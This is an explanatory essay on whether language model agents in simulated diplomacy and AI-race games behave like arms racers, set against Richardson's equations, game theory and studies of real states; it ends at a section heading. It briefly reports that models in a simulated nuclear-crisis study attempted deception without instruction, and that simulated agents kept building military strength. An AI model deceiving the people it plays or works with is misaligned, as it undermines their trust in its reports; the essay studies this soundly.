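# Arms Races Among Language Model Agents, Compared with Formal Models and Human Experiments

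## What is an arms race, and how could one arise among language models?

An arms race is a buildup of weapons in which each side arms because the other does. Most research concerns states. Mathematicians have described races between them with equations, game theorists have worked out how much a calculating rival should spend on arms, and experimenters have had people play small conflict games. Researchers have recently begun to study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put such models in charge of eight fictional nations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Military strength kept rising with every model and in all three scenarios, although the models could also choose to disarm.

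The language models had not been instructed to build up arms. But arms can increase for many reasons, so the increase alone doesn't show whether the nations were racing. It also doesn't show whether the behavior is peculiar to language models, since a formal model of the same situation might predict just as much arming, and people in the same roles might arm more. Populations of interacting language models could reproduce, amplify or dampen what theory predicts, and comparing them with people could give a different result.

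The question matters in practice because armed forces have begun to use these models, especially in wargames, exercises in which participants play out a conflict to test plans. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a laboratory that works for US defense agencies, announced a facility where commercial language models serve as advisers and as enemy leaders in exercises for senior commanders and civilian officials. Its staff hope to run hundreds of games within days. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that parts of the US defense and energy departments and of the intelligence community have asked the laboratory for versions that run on classified networks. Losey's *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (2026) reports that the US Air Force plans to use AI tools on both the American and the enemy side of its games. In November 2025, the Air Force asked industry for agents that could represent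 "every entity" in a game and play against each other. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO wargame about the Arctic that tested whether AI can usefully simulate an adversary. If models play every side and share a tendency to arm, planners may mistake that tendency for evidence of how real conflicts unfold.

Military use of language models has already gone beyond exercises. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Letting a model set an arms budget would go much further, and nobody appears to be planning that. Agents with different owners also increasingly deal with one another in commerce, for instance when trading agents negotiate on a market. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges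 in Multi-Agent Security* that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, so testing each one alone will not reveal the danger. An arms race would be a clear example, since each side's purchases can look defensive when one examines only that side.

### How a simulated nation makes its choices

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes a *language model agent* when an experimenter gives it a role, a state of the world and a list of actions, and has it choose turn after turn. In their simulation, Rivera and colleagues tell each agent that it decides military and foreign policy for a nation named after a color, and that its actions will have real-world consequences. Each day, the agent reads a briefing on all eight nations that covers their histories and aims, their ratings for aggression and willingness to use force, their past actions, and the latest changes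 in their resources. It then writes out private reasoning and chooses up to three of 27 actions, which range from waiting and trade talks to a full nuclear attack. It can also send any number of messages. All eight agents choose at the same time and see the results before the next day begins. The game lasts 14 days.

Two mechanisms update the world between turns. The first is a fixed table of effects that the agents never see. The action "increase military capacities" adds one point to a nation's military score and reduces its economic output by a tenth of a percent. Military disarmament removes one point from the military score and adds one point each to political stability and "soft power", a score for reputation and diplomatic influence. The second is a *referee model*, a separate language model that writes a short account of the consequences, including which nations have drawn closer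 and where tension has grown. The agents read this account the next day. This gives the referee some influence over the outcome, because an account of rising tension may give agents a reason to arm that did not come from any player.

The simulation also uses *self-play*, meaning that the same model plays every side. With GPT-4, for example, eight copies of the model play the eight nations, each with a different briefing. This makes it easy to compare models, but it removes a source of variety that any real group of governments has.

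Researchers often describe the resulting behavior as *emergent*, which here means only that no instruction asks for a buildup, a fairly weak condition. The briefings in this simulation contain plenty of conflict. One nation wants to recover its historic borders "by all available means", and another does not accept that a neighbor is independent, so a reader would hardly expect universal disarmament. Training is another source of such behavior. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, found that models attempted deception and reasoned about their credibility without explicit instruction, and it attributes these abilities to the human writing in their training data, including works on strategy. A model trained on many texts about deterrence may arm because nations in those texts arm. The buildup would still be emergent in this sense, even though the agents did not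 discover it by interacting.

### Arms races, buildups, escalation and war

An *arms buildup* is any rise in a side's stock of arms, whatever its cause. Calling it an *arms race* requires evidence that each side is responding to the other. Imagine two countries that both enlarge their armies by 5% a year, each to please its own weapons industry. A graph of their forces would look like a race, but if one country stopped, the other would continue. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing what one side holds, or what its rival believes it holds, and checking whether the rival's arming changes. The distinction is harder to see in self-play, where copies of the same model play each other, because eight copies of a model inclined to arm will all arm together even if none is responding to the others. Rivera and colleagues treat the steady rise in military strength as an indicator of "arms-race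 dynamics", but the rise alone shows only a buildup.

*Escalation* is a move to more severe hostile actions, and it can happen with no new weapons at all. Rivera and colleagues understand it as a climb from conciliation through posturing and non-violent hostility to violence and finally to nuclear use, and they give each action points according to its rung:

| Kind of action | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
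| De-escalation | Military disarmament | −2 |
| Status quo | Waiting | 0 |
| Posturing | Increasing military capacities | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | Publicly criticizing another nation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | Full invasion | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | Full nuclear attack | 60 |

This scale gives a public rebuke three times the weight of an enlargement of the army. That is defensible as a measure of hostility, but it makes the score a poor measure of arming. A nation that quarrels with everyone but buys no arms will score higher than one that quietly adds to its forces every day.

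War is also different from an arms race. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents can only "attack" or "do nothing", and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. This is a clean way to study whether fear of being attacked leads agents to attack first, but the game cannot produce an arms race because there are no arms to accumulate.

These distinctions matter because the four things do not always occur together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union deployed larger nuclear weapons, put more warheads on each missile and developed better defenses during the Cold War, until the instability pushed them toward arms control treaties. The two never fought each other directly. A country can also start a war without a buildup, by launching a surprise attack with weapons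 it already has. Similarly, a model might attack on the first day, before it had time to arm, and a researcher who counted only weapons would think it restrained. Heavy arming might make attacks rarer by deterring the other side, or more common by frightening it, and researchers who measure only attacks cannot tell which.

### What theory means by an equilibrium

To say that models arm "too much", one needs a prediction of how much arming to expect. Formal theory usually supplies one in the form of a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. The idea is easiest to see in a small game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, study a race between companies to develop AI, not a race in weapons, but the temptation to get ahead of a rival at some risk is similar. In each round two companies choose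 at the same time between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development. A company's immediate payoff is as follows:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company plays Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Company plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A single round, taken by itself, has one equilibrium, in which both companies play Unsafe. Neither then has a reason to switch, since a company that switched alone would see its payoff fall from 2.0 to 0.6. If both play Safe, either could raise its payoff from 1.0 to 2.4 by switching. If only one plays Safe, it gets 0.6 and could get 2.0 by switching.

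An equilibrium can leave both sides worse off than another outcome would. If the payoff for mutual Unsafe play were an invented 0.8 instead of 2.0, both companies would do better under mutual Safe play, which pays each 1.0. Unsafe would still be the better reply to either choice by the rival (2.4 beats 1.0, and 0.8 beats 0.6), so mutual Unsafe play would remain the equilibrium. When people call an arms race wasteful, they usually mean this pattern, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but neither can achieve it alone.

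The equilibrium of one round also doesn't determine the best strategy for a longer game. In the full race of Pham and colleagues, the company that has made the most progress at the end wins a prize of 100, but it may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum set by the experimenters, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe. With the maximum at 90%, a winner who was unsafe half the time has a 45% chance of ending with nothing. With the maximum at 10%, the chance is 5%. A calculating player's best strategy therefore depends heavily on the conditions, and any prediction applies only to a particular set of them.

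Equilibrium reasoning also assumes that players understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22.2% of the time and the expected payoff only 16.7% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about much stronger models. Still, bad arithmetic, like aggression or caution, could explain why a model departs from an equilibrium.

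### Three yardsticks

There are three ways to compare what models do with something else:

- **Direction:** when conditions change, does behavior move the way theory predicts? If higher stakes should bring more arming, do the models arm more?
- **Level against theory:** under given conditions, do models arm more or less than the formal prediction?
- **Level against people:** do models arm more or less than human players in the same game?

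The yardsticks can disagree. Take a game in which each side decides how much of a budget to spend on arms. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Theory predicts | People spend | Models spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower stakes | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Higher stakes | 50 | 60 | 32 |

At lower stakes, the models respond by 30, which is more than the 25 that theory predicts but less than the 40 seen in people. They therefore amplify relative to theory and dampen relative to people. At higher stakes, they dampen relative to both. They move in the predicted direction, but by 2 where theory predicts 25, so reporting only the direction would hide how little they respond. Describing the models as amplifying or dampening is therefore meaningful only if the benchmark and conditions are specified.

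The AI development race provides real numbers for all three. Its formal benchmark is an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population, rather than a Nash equilibrium. The benchmark predicts Unsafe play 99.2% of the time when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, 98.0% when it is 60%, and 1.9% when it is 90%. In one version of the game, which described the race in terms of technology, the small Qwen model played Unsafe 0% of the time at all three levels. It therefore showed none of the predicted change, fell far below the predicted level at low and medium risk, and came within two percentage points of it at high risk. Pham and colleagues caution against reading this as a failed test of the theory, because the benchmark describes strategies competing over time, while the experiment sampled answers to prompts. Another reason for caution is that Qwen understood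 the game poorly.

The comparison with people covered seven other models, and the results varied. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its patterns of play were different. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven recurring patterns. Human players showed all eleven, whereas about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. For a simulation that relies on self-play, this lack of variety may matter as much as the average, since a group of people will usually include both cautious and reckless players and a group of identical models may not.

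## When does an arms race level off, and when does it run away?

The best-known formal model of arms races comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist. Richardson was a Quaker, and began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In his model two rival nations hold arms x and y, and the equations give the speed at which each stock grows:

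dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | Arms | What each nation holds at time t, for example its annual military spending |
| dx/dt, dy/dt | Rates of change | How fast each nation's arms are rising or falling |
| a, b | Reaction coefficients | How much a nation adds per year for each unit its rival holds |
| m, n | Fatigue coefficients | How strongly the burden of a nation's own arms slows its arming |
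| g, h | Grievance terms | Arming that would happen even if the rival had no arms; negative for a contented nation |

Real governments have sometimes followed rules like this. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of Britain before the First World War, which wanted a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Smith also points out that the model's symbols have no fixed interpretation. The coefficient m could stand for economic exhaustion, as Richardson intended, but also for bureaucratic inertia or how fast a government moves toward a target.

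Disarmament does not last in this model if grievances remain. When x and y are both zero, dx/dt equals g, so an aggrieved nation starts arming again at once. If only one nation disarms, its rival's weapons give it a further reason to rearm.

### The balance point

Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which means that mx = ay + g and ny = bx + h. The second equation gives y = (bx + h)/n. Putting this into the first and multiplying by n gives mnx = abx + ah + ng, and therefore

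x* = (ah + ng)/(mn − ab)

The same steps give y* = (bg + mh)/(mn − ab). Whether the two nations ever reach this point depends on what happens when they are some distance away from it. Call the distances X and Y. The grievance terms cancel, leaving dX/dt = aY − mX and dY/dt = bX − nY. The solutions of such a pair of equations are sums of exponentials e^(λt), where λ takes the two values that satisfy

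λ² + (m + n)λ + (mn − ab) = 0

Both values are real numbers. They add up to −(m + n), which is negative, and their product is mn − ab. If mn is greater than ab, both must be negative, so the distances shrink and the race levels off. If mn is less than ab, one value is positive and the distances grow.

If the second nation permanently adds one unit of arms, the first nation's preferred level rises by a/m. That in turn raises the second nation's preferred level by b/n times as much, or ab/(mn) units. If ab/(mn) is less than one, each round of reaction is smaller than the one before and the total increase is finite. Grievances affect where a stable race settles, but not whether it is stable.

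Take two identical nations with m = n = 1 and g = h = 10, and let both start with no arms. If a = b = 0.5, the formula gives (5 + 10)/(1 − 0.25) = 20 for each. If a = b = 1.2, it gives −50, a balance that the nations cannot reach, and their arms grow without limit. This table adds a third case in which neither nation reacts to the other at all:

| Years | Arms of each nation, no reaction | Reaction 0.5 | Reaction 1.2 |
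|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 319.5 |

Arms rise in all three columns, and the early figures barely show how far the columns will diverge. The steady rise that Rivera and colleagues observed over 14 days is therefore compatible with a runaway race, a race that will level off, or no race. Fatigue is also very weak under their rules, because enlarging the army reduces a nation's output so little. With no fatigue (m = 0), a nation with a positive grievance keeps arming forever, even if it ignores its rivals.

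In the model, even two contented nations can race. If the reaction coefficients stay at 1.2 and the fatigue coefficients at 1, but both grievance terms are −10, the balance point is 50 each, and it is unstable. The nations disarm if both start at 49 but arm without limit if both start at 51, although neither wants anything from the other. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* recount Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. In his terms, they mistake a large reaction coefficient for a large grievance term.

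The notes also describe a variant in which nations respond to the gap between their rival's arms and their own. A nation that only wants to catch up stops reacting once it has, and with any fatigue at all the race always levels off. Richardson thought this rivalry had some effect, but rejected it as a full account because real arms races do occur. In a simulation, it therefore matters whether a model responds to its rival's total arms or to the gap between them.

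### More than two nations

Suppose that N identical nations each react to the arms of all the others. If all hold the same amount x, each one's arms change at the rate

dx/dt = [(N − 1)a − m]x + g

The race levels off only if m exceeds (N − 1)a. Differences between the nations die out regardless, at the rate m + a. With m = 1, a = 0.2 and g = 10, two nations settle at 12.5 each, four at 25 and five at 50. Six nations have no balance point. With eight, the number in the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, (N − 1)a − m equals 0.4 and arms grow without limit, even though a and m are the same as for two nations. Smith notes that three countries can likewise be unstable together even if each pair would be stable by itself.

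This result assumes that a nation reacts to each added rival as strongly as it would to a single one. If it instead divided a fixed total reaction among its rivals, so that its reaction to each was a/(N − 1), the number of nations would make no difference. Alliances would also weaken the effect, since a nation has less reason to arm against its allies. Still, a language model that shows restraint in a two-player game could take part in a runaway race among eight players while reacting to each rival in the same way.

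### What delays add

Governments respond to old information, and they need time to pass budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which everything responds to arms as they stood a time τ earlier:

dx/dt = a·y(t − τ) − m·x(t − τ) + g

The equation for y has the same form. The balance point does not move, but mn > ab is no longer enough to make it stable. The delay must also be shorter than

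π[(m + n) − √((m + n)² − 4(mn − ab))] / [4(mn − ab)]

For the stable example above, with reaction coefficients of 0.5, this limit is π/3, or about 1.05 years. With a longer delay, a nation that starts below the balance point of 20 keeps arming after it has passed it, because it is acting on old figures. It then cuts too far for the same reason. Each cycle lasts about four times as long as the delay, with one nation above 20 while the other is below. The swings keep growing in the linear equations, while nonlinear versions can settle into a regular cycle. Faria and Martynyuk also correct an earlier analysis by Hill, which had put the limit three times too high.

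They conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides want it. That goes further than the mathematics, which describes swings in arms but doesn't include war. The result also depends on nations noticing their own burden late. If they noticed it immediately and only their information about the rival were old, mn > ab would guarantee stability for a delay of any length, because each round of reactions would still be smaller than the last. Turn-based simulations always involve some delay, since players choose before they see what the others do that turn. A rise and fall in a language model's arms could therefore come from the timing of the game, without any change in the model's goals.

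### From arms to war

Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war. Smith points out that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead, and that Richardson himself knew of conflicts that no arms race had preceded. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito made the connection between arms and war explicit, and argued that some arms races can lead to peace and some disarmament can lead to war.

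They reason that a nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would survive one. In an invented example, each missile in a surprise attack destroys half an enemy missile on average, and 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter any attacker. If both sides have 300 missiles, the victim of an attack would still have 150, so neither side dares to strike. If both have 100, the victim would have only 50, and deterrence fails. Equal arsenals deter when each side has at least 200. A race from 100 to 300 would therefore make both sides safer, and disarming from 300 to 100 would put them back in danger. But if each missile could destroy one or more enemy missiles, for instance because it carried several warheads, equal arsenals of any size would fail to deter.

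*Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique from 1986, objects that the results depend on questionable assumptions about when leaders would launch or refrain from a nuclear attack, and about what nuclear war would be like. The example depends on the assumption that it takes 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If leaders feared even a handful, small arsenals would deter as well as large ones and disarmament would no longer be dangerous. But even 150 might not restrain leaders who became convinced in a crisis that an attack was coming anyway. The model is most useful as a warning against judging the risk of war by the size of the stockpiles alone.

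### How well do the equations fit real states?

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. The alliances were similar in size, so he assumed that a = b and m = n. Adding the two equations then gives

d(x + y)/dt = (a − m)(x + y) + g + h

If this is right, a graph of the growth in total arms against their level should be a straight line with slope a − m. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, also redefined x as threats minus co-operation, so that trade between the alliances would offset some of their military spending. He treated that trade as constant, which shifts the line without changing its slope. These are the budgets, in millions of pounds, added up by alliance from the national figures in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*:

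| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 |

The total grew by £5.6 million, then £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. These four increases lie almost exactly on a line when plotted against the average total for each pair of years. The line's slope is about 0.73 per year, and because it is positive, reaction outweighed fatigue and the balance was unstable. The line reaches zero growth at £194 million. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson's conclusion that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset that much defence spending, but that they spent £199 million in 1909. Richardson was incredulous at the "marvelously good fit" and thought it showed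 that foreign politics had a machine-like quality in those years.

The fit is less impressive than it looks. Four points are very few for a line whose slope and position are both free. The total also hides differences between the two sides. About three quarters of the German and Austrian increase came in the final year, while French and Russian spending had been rising throughout. The main problem is that the slope gives only the difference between the reaction a and the fatigue m. A reaction of 1.73 with a fatigue of 1 gives the same line as no reaction at all in countries whose military spending feeds its own growth. Smith calls this an identification problem, and adds that two countries both responding to a third could produce similar growth. Smith also cites Dieter Senghaas, who studied the histories of particular weapons and concluded that domestic forces drive armament much more than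 rivals do.

Later researchers had another difficulty when they tried to estimate a and b separately from longer records. If two countries with no contact both raise their military budgets for fifty years because their economies grow, a regression of one budget on the other will show a close relationship, and may suggest a strong reaction where there is none. Economists call this a spurious regression. One safeguard is to test for *cointegration*, where the two series keep returning to a stable relationship instead of drifting apart. But even cointegration doesn't prove a Richardson race. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some cointegration between the two countries' military spending, but not in the form that Richardson's equations require.

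Greece and Turkey have come close to war several times, but the earlier studies that Karamanis and Kechrinioti (2023) reviewed in *The Greek-Turkish rivalry* disagree about whether the two countries have been in an arms race. Some confirmed one, some partly supported it and some rejected it. In Karamanis and Kechrinioti's own analysis of 1960 to 2020, an unexpected rise in one country's military spending had no effect on the other's. However, their method starts from the assumption that neither country's spending affects the other's, and they gave this assumption considerable weight against the data, so they could have missed a modest reaction.

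India and Pakistan provide the best evidence for the equations. Smith reports signs of a stable process of action and reaction between them from 1962 to 1997, which seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. *Rivalry Dynamics*, which covers 1972 to 2020, still finds that each country spends more when the other does. But *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) mentions an alternative analysis, based on the hostility between the two countries, in which the apparent race disappears.

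Studies of many countries at once find more support for arms racing. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, estimate from global data for 1960 to 1999 that reactions between neighbors more than double an initial increase in spending. Goldsmith, in *Arms racing in 'space'*, finds stronger evidence of arms racing than earlier studies had by modeling how spending depends on location and distance. Richardson's equations predict such a multiplier. In the example that settles at 20, raising one nation's grievance term by 1 eventually raises its own arms by 1.33 and its rival's by 0.67. Without any reaction, its own arms would rise by 1 and its rival's would not change.

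But countries in the same region may raise military spending at the same time for reasons other than fear of each other. Dunne and colleagues examined 136 countries between 1988 and 2003 and separated hostile powers from the wider set of countries that affect a nation's security. Spending by the wider set had a clear positive effect on a country's own military spending, while the effect of spending by rivals was small and statistically insignificant. They suggest that governments may be copying their neighbors' latest equipment regardless of any threat, which would mean that much of the apparent arms racing in regional data is closer to imitation.

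The equations are therefore a poor source of numerical predictions for states. Part of the reason may be that the coefficients change over time. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that reactions are unlikely to stay constant, and that a model of two countries leaves out too much of their strategic surroundings. The failures also don't prove that governments ignore their rivals, since a yearly budget is a crude measure of what an army can do. In principle, experimenters can measure a reaction coefficient much more cleanly in a simulation because they can rerun it, whereas historians cannot rerun 1912 with a smaller Russian budget to see what Germany would have done.

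### Reflexes and choices

Many critics object that the nations in Richardson's model make no decisions. They respond to stocks of arms as a thermostat responds to temperature. They cannot offer a treaty, attack, or foresee that they are heading for 320 units of arms in ten years, and the basic equations set no budget limit. Richardson accepted much of this. Smith reports that he said the equations merely describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". On this reading, the runaway case is a warning about what happens if leaders act by reflex, and a government that foresaw it and held back would not refute the model.

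In 1951 Richardson asked whether an arms race could end without fighting. To make his model more realistic, he added a term for "submissiveness", by which a nation that falls far enough behind gives up trying to keep pace. A race can then end with one side backing down, but the nation still follows a rule and does not weigh alternatives. To predict what a calculating government would do, one has to specify what it wants and what arms cost it, as game theorists do.

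However, this objection separates reflex from choice too sharply. Smith notes that in 1975 Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the best strategies of opponents planning for a nuclear war. Careful planning and unthinking reaction could therefore produce the same curves, and a good fit would not show which of the two lay behind the leaders' decisions.

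## What do game theory and contest theory predict about arming?

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two calculating governments that decide at the same time whether to arm. Arming costs c. If only one government arms, it gains an advantage worth μ and its unarmed rival loses d. Both get zero if neither arms, and if both arm, the advantages cancel out and each loses c.

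### Two dilemmas

Suppose that arming costs 4 and that holding back alone costs 10 (all the numbers in these examples are invented). If the advantage from arming alone is worth 6, a government's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Government arms** | 2 | −4 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Arming is the better reply to either choice by the rival, so both governments arm and get −4, although both would prefer zero. If the advantage is worth only 1, the payoffs change in one place:

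| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Government arms** | −3 | −4 |

This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together unless one of them runs off after a rabbit. Each side's best reply is now to match its rival, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both arm. Both sides are better off in the first, and each arms only if it fears that the other will.

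Reassuring a government that its rival will not arm can prevent it from arming in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would arm even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. Someone who sees only that both sides have armed cannot tell which game they were in, and the participants may not know either. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) cites a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway toward the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favored building after working out what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

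### The security dilemma and the spiral

Many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the *security dilemma*. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid Germany's coast and cut off its colonies. When Germany built up a fleet before the First World War, the British thought it could only be meant for use against them. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, pointed out that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would let Britain conquer Germany. Grey was right about that, but the British tended to overlook how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

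A state that arms out of such fear can frighten its rival, which sees the weapons but not the motive and arms too. The first state then takes this response as proof that it was right to be afraid. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's article, describes this "spiral model" as explaining how states that want only security can still drive each other into competition.

The severity of the dilemma depends largely on d, the loss from holding back while the rival arms. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch the continent calmly because it had time to respond once an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, did not have that time and interfered in its neighbors' affairs. In the second table, reducing d from 10 to 3 would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, because the loss from being caught unarmed would then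 be smaller than the cost of the weapons. Jervis adds that invulnerability can also make things worse if a state uses its safety to exploit others. Cooperation is easiest when a rival's cheating does a state little immediate harm but a lasting breakdown would hurt it badly.

### Repetition, and what a known ending does to it

Governments decide about arms year after year, so they can avoid the mutual arming predicted by a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government holds back until the other arms, and then arms forever. The *discount factor*, δ, is how much a government values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. δ can also be the probability of another round.

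In the first table, a government that keeps its side of the bargain gets zero in every round. One that breaks it gets 2 immediately and −4 in every later round, for a total of

2 − 4δ/(1 − δ)

A player gains nothing by breaking the bargain if this is zero or less, which requires δ to be at least 1/3. In general, the threshold is the immediate gain from breaking the bargain divided by the difference between the payoffs from arming alone and arming together, here 2/6. Cheaper weapons raise this threshold. If arming cost 1 instead of 4, arming alone would yield 5 and arming together −1, so restraint would require a δ of at least 5/6. Mutual arming would then be so mild a punishment that it would deter only very patient players. This matters for the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, in which arms are very cheap.

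The strategy also assumes that each side can see what the other has done, so a single false report could start a permanent arms race. Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to arm in every round, arming in every round is still an equilibrium.

Players cannot sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma if both know when it will end. Suppose the last day is day 14. Arming on that day cannot be punished later, so both players arm. On day 13 both know this, so holding back cannot earn them any restraint on day 14, and they arm then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to day 1. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. A known last day matters much less in an assurance game, because mutual restraint is already an equilibrium on that day and players can expect it throughout. If models are told when a game will end and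 arm late in it, their arming is therefore some evidence about whether they are treating it as a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

Patience doesn't always favor peace, however. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out in their survey *Economics of Conflict* (2006) that a war can change the balance of power for many years, whereas a settlement has to be renegotiated repeatedly. A government that cares a lot about the future may therefore fight now to avoid the cost of arming later. Neither side has this option in the repeated dilemma, because neither can eliminate the other.

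### How a small fear can spread

Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because governments don't understand them. If everyone knows that the game is an assurance game, rational governments should be able to settle on restraint. Baliga and Sjöström show that two rational governments may still arm if each is unsure of the other's motives, even when both are almost certainly peaceful.

In their model, a government knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. The cost can include anything that makes leaders reluctant, from money to conscience. A few governments have costs below μ and will arm whatever happens. The others would prefer mutual restraint. A government that expects its rival to arm with probability p does best to arm if its cost is no higher than

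(1 − p)μ + pd

For example, let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 8, with μ = 0.4 and d = 10. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.4 are committed armers. Every government knows this, so p is at least 0.05, and arming is worthwhile for any government with a cost of up to 0.88, which is 11% of them. If 11% will arm, the limit rises to 1.46, which includes 18%. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and then 100%. These are steps in each government's reasoning, not stages of a buildup, so everyone arms at once. The only equilibrium is an arms race, although 95% of governments would rather not have one.

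The fear spreads to everyone if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs below c. This *multiplier condition* holds when costs are evenly spread. If few governments have low costs, the fear can stop spreading before it reaches everyone. For example, if F(c) is (c/8)² and μ is about 1.8, committed armers are still 5% of governments, but the share that arms settles at about 12% because a reluctant government is unlikely to meet one much less reluctant than itself. Universal arming is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

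The argument requires distrust on both sides. If one government's cost were publicly known and high enough, its rival would have no reason to fear it, and the argument would fail. In the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, every agent reads the aims and aggression ratings of all eight nations, so the agents have less reason for this kind of fear than real governments do.

### Can talk stop it?

Before they choose, the governments might exchange messages that are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs, which economists call *cheap talk*. But every government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. If saying "I am peaceful" made rivals hold back, every government would say it, and rivals could learn nothing from it.

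Baliga and Sjöström find a less obvious equilibrium in which talk does carry information. The most aggressive governments send a dovish message because they want to arm against an unarmed rival. The most reluctant send the same message and mean it. Governments in between mainly want to avoid a mismatch with their rival, so they send a hawkish message, which removes the uncertainty:

| Messages | What happens |
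|---|---|
| Both hawkish | Both hold back, since committed armers never send this message |
| One hawkish, one dovish | Both arm |
| Both dovish | Reluctant governments hold back and aggressive ones arm |

Dovish messages now reassure because the fairly tough governments no longer send them. Only a large reluctant group and a small aggressive one still do, so fear can no longer spread through the governments in between. In the example with an even spread of costs, solving the equilibrium conditions gives 19% aggressive, 17% fairly tough and 64% reluctant governments. Both sides hold back in 44% of meetings and both arm in 32%, whereas without talk both arm in every meeting. In the remaining 24%, an aggressive government arms alone against one that trusted it. If committed armers are only 0.5% of the total instead of 5%, both sides hold back in 73% of meetings, and this share approaches 100%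 as committed armers disappear.

Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of these tactics. In the naval agreement of 1935, Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one but did not intend to keep to the limit. Both sides may have meant the dovish messages they sent with the test ban treaty of 1963.

It is doubtful that real players would find this equilibrium, because two governments that have just threatened each other would have to conclude that they can both relax. There is also always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore each other's messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk is useless because each side already knows that the other wants to arm whatever its rival does.

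In a later bargaining model, in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), Baliga and Sjöström find that aggressive moves encourage each other only if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness on one side makes the other more inclined to back down.

### Are several powers more dangerous than two?

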